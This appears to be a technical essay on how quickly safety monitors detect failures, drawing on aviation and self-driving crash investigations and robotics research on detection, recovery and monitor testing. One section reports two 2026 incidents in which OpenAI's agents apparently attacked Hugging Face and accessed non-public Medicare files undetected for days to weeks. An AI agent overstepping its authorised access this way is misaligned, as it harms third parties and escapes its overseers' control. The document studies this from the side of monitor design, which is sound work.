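Ice had already brought down another turboprop on 31 October 1994, near Roselawn, Indiana. The FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212* reports that American Eagle flight 4184 had been holding in icing conditions and was descending on autopilot when it rolled without any command from the crew. All 68 people on board died. According to *AT73, en-route, Roselawn IN USA, 1994*, the autopilot disconnected after the crew retracted the flaps, and rapid, very large roll movements followed.

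Ice behind the de-icing boots had disturbed the airflow ahead of the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that control roll. The air then suddenly pushed the ailerons away from the position needed for level flight. The NTSB found that when this began, keeping the wings level took 60 pounds of force on the wheel. The ice had built up earlier, while the plane was in a holding pattern.

According to the BEA, the French accident board, neither the manufacturer nor the accident boards and regulators of the United States and France had anticipated this mechanism. But the BEA adds that the airline and its crews had been warned that the autopilot might disconnect by itself in icing outside the certified conditions and that the aircraft might then roll. After the accident, the NTSB urged the FAA to prohibit crews from using the autopilot in icing on this type of aircraft, because the autopilot could hide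 a change in how the aircraft was flying.

The events occurred in the same order as in the Comair accident, but Comair provides much clearer evidence of masking because its recorder captured 14 seconds of opposing wheel movement. A sudden reversal may leave less evidence in the control readings beforehand, in which case the remedy is another sensor rather than a better threshold. By 1998 the ATR's manufacturer was evaluating a system that detects turbulent airflow over the wing's upper surface. Another system monitored changes in the sound of the airflow, and the NTSB reports that it detected separation reliably in wind-tunnel tests.

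### Qantas 72: spikes that passed through a filter

A monitor can also fail when a fault is large and abrupt. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three flight data units began sending intermittent false values, called spikes. Two minutes later, spikes in the angle-of-attack data caused the flight control computers to pitch the nose down, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). The event injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reports, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

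The computers processed the angle-of-attack readings with an algorithm that generally handled bad data well. But it could not handle several spikes from a single unit 1.2 seconds apart, according to the report passage quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. A filter can fail this way if it ignores new readings for a fixed time after a spike and then accepts the next one, because another spike may arrive just as the wait ends.

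This filter was supposed to stop false readings before the control system acted on them, so it had no time to raise an alarm and wait for a pilot. According to the ATSB, Airbus later redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one of the three units could not affect it. The redesign did not need a fourth unit, so the existing readings already contained enough evidence to reject the spikes, but the original rule did not use it properly.

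Investigators found the faulty rule without identifying the cause of the spikes. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) reports that they could attribute the spikes only to a rare internal or external trigger. The same kind of unit malfunctioned on another Qantas flight that December, yet the ATSB knew of only one pitch-down caused by the design limitation. A pitch-down evidently depended on the timing of the spikes as well as on a faulty unit.

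### Uber's test car: a delay added to avoid false alarms

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) examines the death of a 49-year-old woman hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car was driving itself, with an operator on board to take over if needed. According to techyes' *Uber self driving crash death reason ntsb documents* (2019), which describes the NTSB's documents, the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly misclassified her. With each new classification, the software had to calculate a new path for her.

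Uber's self-driving system decided that it needed emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact, according to METRO Magazine, which drew on the NTSB's preliminary report. Uber's engineers had added a feature that suppressed planned braking for one second so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. The NTSB found that the operator looked up about a second before impact and began steering 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour. She began braking only after the car had hit the woman, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

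A simple calculation shows how much a one-second delay can matter. Suppose a car travelling at 39 miles per hour brakes at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it receives the command. With 1.3 seconds left before impact, it is about 23 metres from the pedestrian and needs about 22 metres to stop. If the command comes one second later, the car is only 5 metres away and hits her at about 34 miles per hour. Real brakes take time to build up force, so immediate braking might not have prevented the collision, but it would have made it much less severe.

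Accounts differ on whether the operator received a warning. According to the preliminary report, as quoted by KQED, the system "is not designed to alert the operator". IEEE Spectrum's account of the later investigation describes an alert at the start of the one-second delay. An alert at that moment would have given a distracted operator very little time.

The preliminary report also states that the system was operating normally and produced no faults or diagnostic messages. A monitor that checked only the health of the computers and sensors would therefore have detected nothing wrong. But there was evidence of a problem, because the car had been tracking an object for several seconds and changing its classification. The car responded more slowly than it needed to, partly because its designers had deliberately accepted a slower response to reduce false alarms. The NTSB found that the probable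 cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

### Tesla Autopilot: control returned in the last second

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has examined many crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision. In the document that opened investigation EA22-002, NHTSA reported on 16 crashes at scenes with emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. It found that Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than one second before the first impact. Collision warnings sounded immediately before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half.

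The emergency scenes had come into view much earlier. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that they were visible for an average of about eight seconds where video was available. NHTSA later estimated how long the hazard was visible in a larger group of 109 crashes.

| Time for which the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
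| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour. If the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the driver needs a warning about 3.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. A warning in the last second leaves no time to brake. On these assumptions, the hazard was visible early enough in at least 59 of the 109 crashes, or 54 per cent, although actual speeds varied and the driver could sometimes have avoided a crash by steering.

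Human supervision often failed as well. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with suitable vehicle data, drivers did not brake or braked less than one second before the crash. In 78 per cent, they did not steer or steered less than one second before it. A last-moment handover therefore relied on a driver who, in most of these crashes, had not yet responded to the hazard.

When a hazard was in view for at least five seconds, the late warning probably reflects slow detection rather than too little evidence. But a reviewer who knows the car is about to crash can pick out a hazard more easily than a driver or a computer could at the time. Where the hazard was visible for less than two seconds, even an immediate alarm might have come too late. The average time at which Autopilot gave up control also does not show why it did so. It may have responded to the hazard, to a system limit or to something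 the driver did.

### Two OpenAI incidents: delays of days and weeks

The delays can be far longer for software agents, which may act without anyone watching. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents were probably responsible.

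An earlier incident took longer to come to light. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, about eight weeks later, according to its own account, cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The government's systems had not detected the breach either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would examine why.

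The response was delayed even after the access was discovered. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency responsible for the portal read the email the next day, told Australia's cyber-security authorities on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. An alarm that reaches the wrong inbox or waits for an investigation to finish delays the response, just as a slow detector does.

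If the unauthorised access itself counts as the failure, the survival gap was about minus nine days in the first incident and minus eight weeks in the second. An alarm during the first day of the Hugging Face attack could still have helped, because the attack continued until 13 July. A daily review that recognised the activity would have shortened both delays to about a day.

The dates do not show whether such a review could have recognised it. OpenAI eventually identified its agents' role in both incidents, so evidence existed by then. It may not have been available while the agents were acting, and in the Hugging Face case some of it may have come from the victim. The dates also do not show how many harmless actions a monitor would have flagged before it found the harmful ones. Timing alone therefore cannot establish whether the problem in either incident was a slow detector, too little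 evidence or no evidence.

### Why accidents cannot show how often warnings fail

Late warnings are overrepresented in accident records because timely warnings often prevent accidents. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft encounter dangerous ice and the warning comes too late on 20 of them. Ten of those 20 crash, as do five of the 980 that receive a timely warning. The warning was therefore late in two-thirds of the 15 accidents, but in only 2 per cent of the encounters. The Tesla figures have the same limitation because they omit every occasion on which the system or driver responded in time.

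The FAA lists six icing incidents between June 1989 and April 1995 on the type of aircraft Comair was flying, all with an unexpected loss of speed and a roll upset. These near misses show that the fatal flight was not an isolated event, but to calculate a rate, investigators would also need the number of flights that encountered similar ice, including those whose crews noticed nothing unusual and filed no report.

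The Qantas case is unusual because the ATSB reported the total flight hours for the aircraft types involved. The pitch-down was the only known one of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. If such events occur independently at a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from about one in 5 million hours to one in 1.1 billion. At the observed rate, a million hours of testing would have had about a 3.5 per cent chance of revealing the problem. These figures are for one flaw in one algorithm and cannot be applied to a learned controller.

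Better detectors are also easy to invent in hindsight. After the Comair crash, an investigator could find many rules that would have fired a few seconds before the disconnection, such as one that compares the wheel position with the bank. But the wheel also moves against the bank whenever an aircraft rolls out of an ordinary turn, so a crude version of that rule would cause frequent false alarms. To test it fairly, engineers would have to fix its threshold in advance, then run it on recordings from other icing encounters and thousands of uneventful flights.

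## Designing monitors that warn early enough

Engineers can design a monitor by working backwards from the failure it should prevent. Detecting a fault, choosing a response and carrying it out must all finish before the agent fails, so detection can take only the time that the other two steps leave.

### The time budget

Safety standards for cars and industrial plants define the time available to respond to a failure. ISO 26262, which covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism responds. Its 2018 edition divides the response into a detection interval and a reaction interval, which together must fit inside the fault-tolerant interval. IEC 61511, which covers chemical plants and other process industries, defines process safety time as the period between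 a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety system did nothing. A common rule of thumb is that the safety system should respond within half of that period.

ISO 26262 requires using the shortest time to the hazard, but Hong reports an average of 25 steps for Hopper, the one-legged robot. Some robots presumably fell sooner, so a cautious time budget would start from those cases.

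Suppose a robot falls 25 steps after a fault, a recovery takes 10 steps, and choosing it takes 2. The recovery must begin by step 15 to finish before the fall, so step 15 is the recoverability horizon. The alarm must sound 2 steps earlier, which leaves 13 steps for detection.

Lorden's bound implies that a detector with 10,000 steps between false alarms can average a 13-step delay only if the fault shifts the prediction errors by about 1.2 standard deviations. If the detector could use all 25 steps, a shift of 0.86 would be enough. Even with a shift of 1.2, many alarms would take more than 13 steps. A moving sum over 13 errors, with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in 1,000 steps, would have about a 73 per cent chance of detecting that shift in time. Raising that chance to 99 per cent requires a shift of about 1.7.

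If the fault shifts the errors by only 1, the best detector takes about 18 steps on average, 5 too many. Any one of these changes would bring the average delay within the budget:

| Change | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the fall | 25 steps | 31 steps |
| Shorten the recovery | 10 steps | 4 steps |
| Accept more false alarms | One per 10,000 steps | One per 665 steps |
| Add an equally informative signal with independent noise | Delay of 18 steps | Delay of 9 steps |

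On a robot that takes 50 steps a second, the third change increases the false-alarm rate from one every 200 seconds to one every 13. That rate is tolerable only if responding to an alarm causes very little disruption.

Training a larger world model did not make drift easier to detect in Hong's simulation. Widening the network's layers from 128 to 1,024 units cut the normal mean squared error for HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, from 0.254 to 0.145, yet the detection thresholds hardly changed. Hong attributes this to the detectors measuring each error against its normal spread. That accounts for the result only if the drift's effect on the error shrank in proportion to that spread.

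### A detection deadline that depends on the state

The time available to raise an alarm changes as a machine moves. The alarm can come later for a cart in the middle of a platform than for one near the edge. In *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) therefore recalculate the deadline while the machine runs.

Their method starts from the most recent trusted state. For each step after that, it calculates a region containing every state the machine could reach under any permitted command and any disturbance up to a known size. The deadline is the last step before this region touches the unsafe region. For example, if a cart can move at most 0.2 metres per step and its last trusted position was 2.7 metres from the edge, it could go over at step 14, so the deadline is 13 steps. At 0.9 metres from the edge, the deadline is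 4 steps.

The monitor averages the size of the prediction error over a window as long as the deadline, up to a preset maximum. When the window shrinks, the monitor rechecks the readings that would otherwise drop out of it unexamined. Short windows average out less noise and the alarm threshold stays the same, so they cause more false alarms. If the monitor averaged independent Gaussian errors and raised an alarm when the average exceeded one standard deviation of a single error, a 13-step window would give a false alarm about once in 6,400 checks, and a 4-step window about once in 44. Zhang and colleagues accept more false alarms near danger in return for fewer elsewhere. They tested the method in several simulators and on a small autonomous vehicle.

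The length of the window over which a monitor averages prediction error can serve as an upper limit on the detection delay. Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong describe a trade-off for detectors of this type, in which shorter windows give faster alarms but more false ones. The limit holds only for faults that push the average error over the threshold. Smaller faults can go undetected however short the window is.

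The deadline also leaves no time for recovery, because it runs until the machine might become unsafe. *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Xu, Chen and colleagues, describes a detector that allows for recovery by using the highest threshold that keeps the machine recoverable at each of the next K steps. The machine is recoverable if some sequence of commands would return it to a target region without it leaving the safe region. This has to hold for every state the machine could actually be in, because the sensors may be wrong. When the error crosses the threshold, a recovery controller takes over. In the 25-step example, K would have to be at least 2 to cover the time needed to choose a response.

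The guarantee depends on a linear model of the machine, disturbances of limited size, and sensors that measure every part of its state. A hopping robot with a learned policy does not meet these conditions. Its reachable region is hard to calculate, and a very cautious estimate might include a fall within a step or two from any state, which would keep the monitor constantly at its most sensitive setting. Engineers could instead measure the time to collapse from many simulated states and use the shortest times as deadlines, but they would lose the guarantee.

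### Watching the distance to failure

A large prediction error means a reading was unexpected, but the robot may not be about to fall. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, directly monitors how close the machine is to failure. A complex controller, such as a learned policy, runs the machine in normal conditions, while a simpler one that engineers can analyse stands by. A switching rule hands control to the simple controller just before the machine leaves the set of states from which that controller can recover. Aerospace engineers call this general approach run-time assurance.

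The tipping robot from the theory of detection delay illustrates the difference. Its deviation starts at 1 centimetre and grows by a factor of e^0.1 per step, so it falls after 39 steps, long before the best detector would pick up a shift of half a standard deviation in the prediction errors. Suppose a simple balancing controller can recover from a deviation of up to 15 centimetres and takes 2 steps to take over. A rule that switches to this controller at 12 centimetres triggers at step 25, so the controller takes over at step 27, when the deviation is 14.9 centimetres. If the tilt sensor is accurate to a centimetre, one reading is enough to trigger the switch.

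The same rule also catches failures that occur without a fault. For example, a tilt limit could have responded to Hopper's ordinary falls, which a monitor for sensor drift could not have predicted.

However, the switching rule needs a reliable measurement of the distance to failure. In Hong's simulation, a tilt monitor would have received correct data, but a simple controller that used the faulty velocities could still have failed. An offset in the tilt sensor itself would have given both the rule and the controller wrong data.

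The method also needs a controller that can recover from a useful range of states. Engineers may not have one for a robot that stays upright only by hopping. If the controller can recover from only a few states, the rule must switch early and often, and the robot spends much of its time in a slower, more cautious mode. Switching late leaves too little chance of recovery, as the autopilot's hand-over in the Comair accident showed.

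Distance to failure is harder to define for a robot that has to put a mug in a cabinet, so some monitors measure progress instead. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, developed monitors that check for inconsistent actions and stalled progress and need no examples of failure. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CycleVLA*, trained vision-language-action models to output an estimate of progress through each subtask along with their movements. When a subtask is nearly complete, a separate vision-language model checks the camera images and decides whether the robot should continue or go back. It checks then because many failures happen between subtasks and the signs, such as a misaligned peg that is about to jam, are often visible just before. The robot can still drop or break something between checks.

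### Sensors that fail for different reasons

The outside monitor that Hong recommends for fragile agents helps only if it has different information from an internal monitor or gets it sooner. If it received the same readings and computed the same prediction error, it would be no faster than the internal one.

A monitor that compares two velocity sensors could detect Hopper's velocity offset more easily than one that relies on prediction error. At the drift speed that made the robot fall in about 25 steps, the offset had reached 0.65 by step 13, assuming a single reading carried all of it. Most of that offset could cancel in the prediction error, leaving as little as 0.05, but a second sensor without the fault would differ from the first by the full 0.65.

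The second sensor must also be unlikely to fail at the same time as the first. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues do not rely on duplicate sensors, reasoning that the same noise would affect them all. Two identical cameras, for example, can fog over at the same time. Wheel encoders and satellite positioning both measure a car's speed, as Xu and colleagues note, but they depend on different physical effects. With only two sensors, the agent can tell from a disagreement that there is a fault but not which sensor is faulty, so it may have to stop. A third, independent sensor can help identify the faulty one.

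Additional sensors add false alarms, but compensating for them delays detection only slightly. If either of two detectors can raise an alarm, each must have half the original false-alarm rate to keep the total unchanged. At one false alarm per 10,000 steps, this lengthens each detector's delay by about 7.5 per cent under Lorden's bound. The main drawbacks are the extra hardware, weight and calibration.

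Faster access matters most when collapse takes a fraction of a second. Hopper's 25 steps last 0.2 seconds, too short for a person to see the problem and respond. A remote computer would have to receive the data, analyse it and send a command in that time. Outside supervision is more realistic for slower failures, such as a software agent misusing its access for several days.

### Rejecting a bad reading at once

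A filter can keep a bad reading from reaching the policy, so the agent does not have to wait for evidence to accumulate. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues built one for agents with several sensors. At each step, the world model predicts a compressed description of the situation, then revises it using the new readings. Surprise is the size of that revision, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. When some readings cause abnormally high surprise, the filter looks for the combination of sensors with the least surprise, and the policy acts on their readings.

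Training removes some sensors at random so that the agent learns to work without them. Otherwise, a missing sensor would itself be surprising. In a driving simulator, the researchers corrupted up to five sensors with noise, glare, delays and other disturbances. As more sensors failed, the agent with the filter scored higher than an unmodified agent. At least one sensor remained unaffected in every test.

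For agents with a single sensor, Zollicoffer and colleagues tested a version that discards badly corrupted observations and acts on the world model's prediction instead. This can keep the agent working through a brief interruption, but the predictions become less reliable the longer the interruption lasts. In an unstable system like the tipping robot, an initial error of 1 centimetre grows to 3.7 centimetres in 13 steps.

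Filtering works best against large, sudden errors. Suppose a filter judges each reading separately and discards one normal reading in 10,000. With Gaussian noise, it would discard about 90 per cent of readings shifted by 5 standard deviations, but only 0.3 per cent of those shifted by 1. Losing a normal reading is much less disruptive than an emergency stop, so the filter can be stricter than an alarm. If it discards one normal reading in 100, it catches 75 per cent of readings shifted by 3 standard deviations, but still only 9 per cent of those shifted by 1.

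A filter that rejects unexpected readings can miss slow drift. A world model with memory may also absorb the drifting readings into its estimate of the situation, so that the faulty sensor matches its predictions and a correct one does not. The filter can also reject correct readings, because a real event can be as unexpected as a sensor fault. If it discards the first clear view of a pedestrian, it makes the car less safe. Engineers also need to test filters with repeated faults, since the Qantas flight computers failed to filter out spikes that came a particular interval apart.

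### Giving the agent more time

A slower collapse leaves more time for detection. Halving the tipping robot's rate of instability increases the time it takes to fall from 39 steps to 78. With 12 steps reserved for the response, the time for detection rises from 27 steps to 66, and the smallest shift that the best detector can, on average, catch in time falls from about 0.83 standard deviations to 0.53.

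A wider stance, a lower centre of gravity or a more robust policy could have this effect. Training a policy with false sensor offsets might make Hopper more tolerant, although training can't cover every fault. A policy that compensates well can also hide a fault, so the monitor should track how close the policy's commands are to their limits.

Slower operation helps too. Suppose a car can detect an obstacle 60 metres ahead and brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

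| Speed | Braking distance | Time left for detection and decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 64 m | None |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 29 m | 1.6 s |
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | 16 m | 2.9 s |

Slowing down shortens the braking distance and gives the car more time to cover the rest. But every trip then takes longer, including those on which nothing goes wrong. An agent could limit this delay by slowing down only after a weak warning and stopping after a strong one. The weak warning could then have a lower threshold, because a false one would delay the agent only a little.

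In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) put socks on the rear wheels of a model car to reduce its grip. The car began to slip and sometimes spun out in corners, and its reward fell by about 20 per cent. After more training, the policy learned on its own to drive slightly slower and avoid slipping, for a slightly lower reward than before.

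### Recovering from a later alarm

A better recovery method can move the recoverability horizon later, so that an alarm that would have been too late comes in time. In *RESCUE*, 61 failed runs could be replayed without random errors in the arm's movements. Letting the policy continue rescued none of them, while the scripted recovery rescued 31 from at least one saved state.

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) uses a simpler recovery. A small network reads the internal activity of a vision-language-action model and estimates the probability that the run will fail. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, between 0.90 and 0.99 depending on the model, the arm retraces its recent path and the policy tries again. The controller reverses the arm's measured movements rather than its commands, because an obstacle may have prevented the arm from carrying out a command.

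Backtracking helped two of three models more than extra time did. Doubling the step limit on a set of long household tasks raised success by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points. With the limit already doubled, backtracking added 7.4 points for the weakest model, 7.1 for another and 1.6 for the strongest. Landeg and Tambe had chosen the settings partly on the same test conditions. In conditions they had not used to choose the settings, the strongest model gained only 0.7 points.

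*CycleVLA* also sends the arm back, to the start of an earlier subtask. The model then proposes several sequences of movements, and the robot follows the one closest on average to the others. *VLA-Corrector* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) leaves the arm where it is and adds a short recovery instruction to the original task, suited to the stage the robot has reached. The unchanged policy then tries to correct the mistake.

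| Response and robot policy | Simulated tasks | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retracing the arm's path, SmolVLA | Long tasks | 61.0% | 68.4% |
| Retracing the arm's path, π0-FAST | Long tasks | 85.3% | 92.4% |
| Retracing the arm's path, π0.5 | Long tasks | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| Added recovery instruction, π0.5 | Standard tasks | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Progress checks and return to an earlier subtask, π0.5 | Altered tasks | 65.0% | 86.0% |

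The tests used different tasks and step limits, so the rows cannot be used to rank the methods. Recovery probably does not account for the whole gain in the last row. Ma and colleagues also retrained the policy on tasks divided into subtasks, and one of the largest improvements, from 65.7 to 96.7 per cent, came when they reworded the instructions. Dividing a reworded instruction into simple steps could make it easier to follow even without recovery. Their tests on a real robot are more direct evidence that recovery helps. The system corrected about 80 per cent of the failures they caused by interfering with the task, for instance by moving the target and putting another object in its place.

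Going back a fixed distance may not be far enough if the mistake began long before the alarm. *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026) describes a method that finds the last movement that made real progress, then searches the history up to that point for the moment that best matches the present scene. The method can go back further the longer the robot has gone without progress.

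None of these methods can undo every change. Moving an arm back does not return a displaced object to its place, and the arm may push the object further on the way. A dropped glass stays broken, and a fallen Hopper cannot get back up by reversing its movements. Backtracking suits tasks in which the first mistake leaves the robot and its surroundings mostly intact.

Recovery and the checks before it also take time. The trigger in *VLA-Corrector* needs four positive results in a row and checks every two steps, so it fires at least 6 steps after the first positive result. That delay reduces false alarms but would use nearly half of a 13-step detection budget. Asking a large model to review each correction can take far longer. In one run described in *FastHarness* (2026), a recovery that covered 50 steps of movement took 480 seconds and used about 161,000 tokens. A walking robot cannot wait eight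 minutes, though a robot sorting bottles on a table perhaps can.

The harm from unnecessary interventions also matters more as the policy improves. On one set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure. Landeg and Tambe point out that spoiling 1 per cent of those successes would lose more than rescuing every failure would gain. A recovery that helps a weak policy may therefore need a stricter threshold, or need to be removed, once the policy is good enough.

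### Retraining after an alarm

When damage is permanent, the agent needs to learn a new way of moving. Domberg and Schildbach extended their earlier monitor so that an alarm starts further training. The alarm sounds when the error in the predicted readings or the predicted reward moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average. The world model and the policy then learn from new experience until both have stabilized.

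| Robot | Change | Time until behaviour stabilised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged walker | Gear ratio of one joint halved | Under 10,000 steps (2 minutes) |
| Simulated four-legged robot | Speed of one leg's motors cut to a third | About 5,000 steps (4 minutes) |
| Real model car | Moved from simulation to the laboratory | About 10,000 steps (8 minutes) |

The walker kept losing its balance while it learned, the four-legged robot tripped and sometimes fell, and the car crashed into the track boundary. The car needed about 40,000 steps, over half an hour at 20 steps a second, to regain the rewards it had earned in simulation. One run with the four-legged robot never settled, and the system eventually stopped the attempt.

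Retraining takes thousands of steps and only 25 are available, so it can repair an agent for later attempts but cannot prevent the first fall. It also requires a machine that survives its mistakes or a safe place to practise. A large drop in reward triggered the four-legged robot's alarm, so the robot's performance had already suffered by then.

Averaging over all the readings again hid a change. When the socks reduced the car's grip, the error in its rate of turn rose sharply, but the average error barely changed. Retraining also hides damage from the monitor, because once the world model has learned how the damaged machine moves, the damage no longer produces unusual errors. Engineers should keep the original model, or at least a record of the change, so that they still have evidence that a part needs repair.

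### Testing a monitor before deployment

A useful test continues the simulation after a fall, so that the time to collapse and the detection delay come from the same episode. Recording both in seconds as well as steps lets researchers compare machines that run at different speeds.

The testers should next establish the false-alarm rate on fault-free runs that were not used to set the threshold, because the actual rate can be much higher than intended. In *RESCUE*, thresholds set for false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs produced them in an average of 26.5 per cent for one monitor on held-out data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that false alarms come at most once per 10,000 steps, a monitor must run for about 30,000 fault-free steps without a false alarm, which takes 10 minutes at 50 steps a second. For a limit of one false alarm a day, the test takes three days. The runs should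 include harmless changes that the monitor must tolerate, such as a new floor surface.

The faults should range from very slow to sudden. Hong's range of drift intensities, spaced more closely where detection was expected to begin, is a good starting point if testers add a condition with no drift and periodic faults as large as the steady ones. *HELM* (2026) tests robots that manipulate objects. Between two parts of a task, the simulator either moves an object by up to 5 centimetres in each direction or reverses the state of the gripper, with no visible signal. The share of disturbed runs in which the robot still completes the task is a good measure of recovery, but testers would have to vary the size of the disturbance and record the alarm times to find out which faults cause failure before the monitor raises an alarm.

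An average survival gap can hide episodes in which the robot fails before the alarm. Suppose a robot always falls 30 steps after a fault, and the alarm takes 5 steps in 70 per cent of episodes and 55 steps in the other 30 per cent. The average delay is 20 steps, so the average survival gap is +10 steps, yet the robot falls before the alarm in 30 per cent of episodes. For each fault speed, the report should therefore give the full distributions of the time to collapse and the detection delay, and the share of episodes in which failure comes first. That share should include episodes that end in failure with no alarm.

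The same calculation should then use the recoverability horizon as the deadline:

late share = share of recoverable episodes with no alarm, or with alarm time + decision time > recoverability horizon.

Testers can find the horizon by replaying saved states, as in *RESCUE*. They should separately count episodes that were never recoverable after the fault, and compare the share of alarms that come too late with the same share for alarms raised at random times.

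The number of episodes limits how much a good result can prove. To rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that alarms come late in more than 1 per cent of episodes, a test needs about 300 episodes without a late alarm at each fault speed of interest.

Testers should finish with a set of runs, with and without faults, in which the alarm triggers the real response, and compare the results with matching runs in which nothing intervenes. The runs with the real response include the delays of the actual hardware and software, and the comparison shows how many otherwise successful runs false alarms spoil.
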